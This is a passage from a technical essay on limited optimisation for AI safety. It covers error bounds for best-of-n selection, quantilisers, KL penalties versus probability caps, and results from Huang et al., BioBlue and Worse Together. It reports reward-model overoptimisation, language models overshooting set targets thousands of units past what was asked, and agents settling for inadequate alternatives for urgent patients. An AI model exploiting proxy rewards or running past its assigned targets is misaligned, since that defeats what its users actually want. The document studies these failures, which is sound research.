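A second line of work asks how much damage an inaccurate reward model can do. Let ε² be its average squared error on answers from the base model. Squared error is never negative, so we can treat it like a hidden loss: for the answers that best-of-n returns, its average is at most nε². The average size of the error is therefore at most

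ε√n.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of ε = 0.01 could grow to 0.1 at n = 100 and to 1 at n = 10,000, where the scores may be useless. The same limit applies to a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that for some tasks the loss does grow this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. If n is small, however, the draws may not include a good answer. With the best choice of n, best-of-n is nearly optimal if some good policy gives no answer much more probability than the base model does. If good policies must make a few answers far more probable than the base model does, best-of-n can do much worse than the best possible method, whatever n is.

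Their alternative gives each answer the probability

γ(x) × max(0, (u(x) − λ)/β),

where the designer chooses β and the algorithm finds the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor on γ(x) is zero for scores below λ and then rises in a straight line, whereas a quantiliser's factor jumps from 0 to 1/q. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the largest factor is 10, the rule draws only from the top fifth, favours the better answers within it, and reaches an average percentile of 0.93. Drawing more samples doesn't make it select harder, because β alone sets how selective it is.

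Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small open language model, and four reward models. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model. Best-of-n chose among n = 8,192 samples.

| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | GEMMA-RM (2B) | LLAMA-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
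|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, alternative | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, alternative | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, alternative | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Even with 8,192 samples, best-of-n did worse than the base model in only two of the twelve cases, both with the smallest reward model. The alternative scored higher than best-of-n in eight cases, but many differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the alternative, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for it but kept n fixed rather than choosing a good n for best-of-n.

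The right n also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation has nothing to gain and may do harm. Their proof treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve.

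The test of the formula used 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, all generated by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judges, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log M. That 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the diminishing returns.

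A value of n that is safe with one reward model may be too large with another. All these experiments measured average quality, which could hide rare disasters. They also did not test the plain quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction, so we have no direct comparison of it with best-of-n on language models.

In 2025 Google DeepMind judged that most methods of limited optimisation were untested in frontier systems. Newer experiments by Khalaf, Huang and Aouad and their colleagues haven't changed this much, because they all drew answers from open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues note that developers of frontier models use best-of-n widely in training. That use is meant to get better answers and doesn't test whether the cap prevents harm.

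### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Developers more often train the language model itself, using the KL penalty described earlier. Such training can make a few very unlikely answers far more common than a cap would allow.

Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of about 10 nats. Suppose the base model gives some harmful answer with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴³. Best-of-60,000 returns that answer less than one time in 10³⁸. A trained model with the same divergence could return it about one time in ten.

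The strategy behind the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which favours scores above a huge threshold t, can cost very little divergence. Let T be the base probability of such a score. Raising it to 1/t adds about 1 to the average score and costs roughly

(1/t) × log(1/(tT)).

If scores have a heavy tail with T = 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the model produces scores above 1,000 a million times as often as before, yet its divergence is negligible, at about 0.013 nats. Capping the increase at a factor of 10 would limit such scores to at most one in 100 million samples. If scores follow a standard bell curve, the same method gives a divergence of about 5 nats at t = 10, and the divergence rises further as t grows.

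Kwa and colleagues looked for a way to get a large gain in average score for little divergence by searching for strings of text that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scores very highly. A model that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Selecting the best of several ordinary answers would gain far more for the same divergence. The search covered a minute share of the possible strings, so it doesn't rule out one that would gain more for the same divergence, but the theorem's worst case evidently isn't easy to reach. Training may also never find the policies that the theorem describes.

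Gao and colleagues tested the penalty and found that strengthening it made training settle earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that training needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the score, and far more before the score fell. The same limit in nats therefore restricts the two methods to different degrees.

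A cap avoids this problem, but a loose cap gives little protection. Best-of-60,000 could still multiply the expected hidden loss by 60,000. Huang and colleagues' penalty lies between a cap and a KL penalty. It is proportional to the average of (p(x)/γ(x) − 1)² under γ, so it penalises very large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. If scores are at most R, no answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of R/β, compared with as much as exp(R/β) under a KL penalty of the same strength.

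### Telling a model to hold a target

Reward models and caps impose a choice rule from outside. A user can also tell a language model to act like a satisficer by keeping a quantity near a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in simple text simulations. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps per task.

In one task, each model had to keep a single level near its target while the level drifted at random. At each step the model chose how much to add, and it lost reward if the level strayed more than 10 units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

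Both models often failed when they had two independent levels to control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then added to one level at every step until it finished 227 units above target. In another run, the model added increasing amounts, up to 325 units in a step, and finished nearly 11,000 units too high. The model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective throughout.

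Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway maximiser. The model certainly wasn't satisficing, but it wasn't maximising the reward either, because a competent maximiser would have stopped adding units. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added and lost 10 for each unit by which the level missed the target, so at the end of the worst run it was losing more than 100,000 points per step.

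The same is true of a task in which the model divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. GPT-4o mini soon put everything into one goal and ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. An even split would have earned about 337 points from the harvest instead of 236 and avoided a large penalty for imbalance. A hint that balance was necessary helped but didn't prevent all such failures.

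One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that the models copied their own recent actions. This fits with the failures starting after a period of good behaviour. If it is right, the copying caused the failures, and the models weren't consistently following any of the three rules.

Success on the single target doesn't show that a model is a satisficer either. The level fell by 1 unit per step on average, so any agent that kept it in range had to add about 100 units over the run. A maximiser could gain only a few extra points by staying near the top of the range. A better test would reward the model for overshooting a target it has been told is enough, and check whether it stops there.

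Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected runs and common patterns instead of overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the results are a reason to test whether models keep to a target over long runs, but they don't predict how today's models would do.

### Separate agents with shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a large test of current models in shared outcomes. In each scenario, several users had requests that competed for one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In others each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in total, but did not test every model in every setting.

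The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could communicate. The computing budget and software release figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
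|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

Separate agents without messages did much worse on the computing budget, with 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 agents did better without messages than with them.

The causes had little to do with how the agents ranked their options. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before ordering. A check that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed 73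 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46 per cent.

One result from the clinic looks like satisficing with too low a standard. When Sonnet 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had often settled for an alternative such as a waiting list or self-care advice. Instructions that ruled out such alternatives and required agents to act promptly on what they heard raised success to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 95 per cent for Opus 5, above the coordinators' scores. This resembles raising an aspiration level, but the instructions also gave the agents more information about what the clinic wanted, which would help a maximiser too.

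Paliskara and colleagues varied the grouping of agents, the models and the instructions, but not the agents' choice rule, so their results can't show whether maximisers, satisficers or quantilisers do best with a shared resource. The coordinator also saw every request, so its advantage may come as much from that information as from making one joint choice. To compare the rules, an experiment would have to hold the models, information and scores fixed. Each agent could draw the same number of plans and then take the best, the first acceptable one, or a random one from the top fraction.

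A simpler experiment shows why the rule could matter. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), language-model agents chose between two services, A and B, without seeing each other's choices. In one situation, nine agents remained, and A could complete six jobs while B could complete two. Some groups saw a record that A had recently completed a job. When all nine agents responded by choosing A, it completed six jobs and B was idle.

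The agents had identical prompts, so only randomness could make them choose differently. Had they known the capacities and the number of agents, the symmetric mixed equilibrium would have been for each to choose A with probability 0.81, completing 7.29 jobs on average. Nine maximisers that all rate A higher would all choose A. Nine quantilisers with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.62 would happen to choose A at almost exactly the equilibrium rate, because their cap is 0.5/0.62 ≈ 0.81. With q = 0.5 or less, they would all choose A too.
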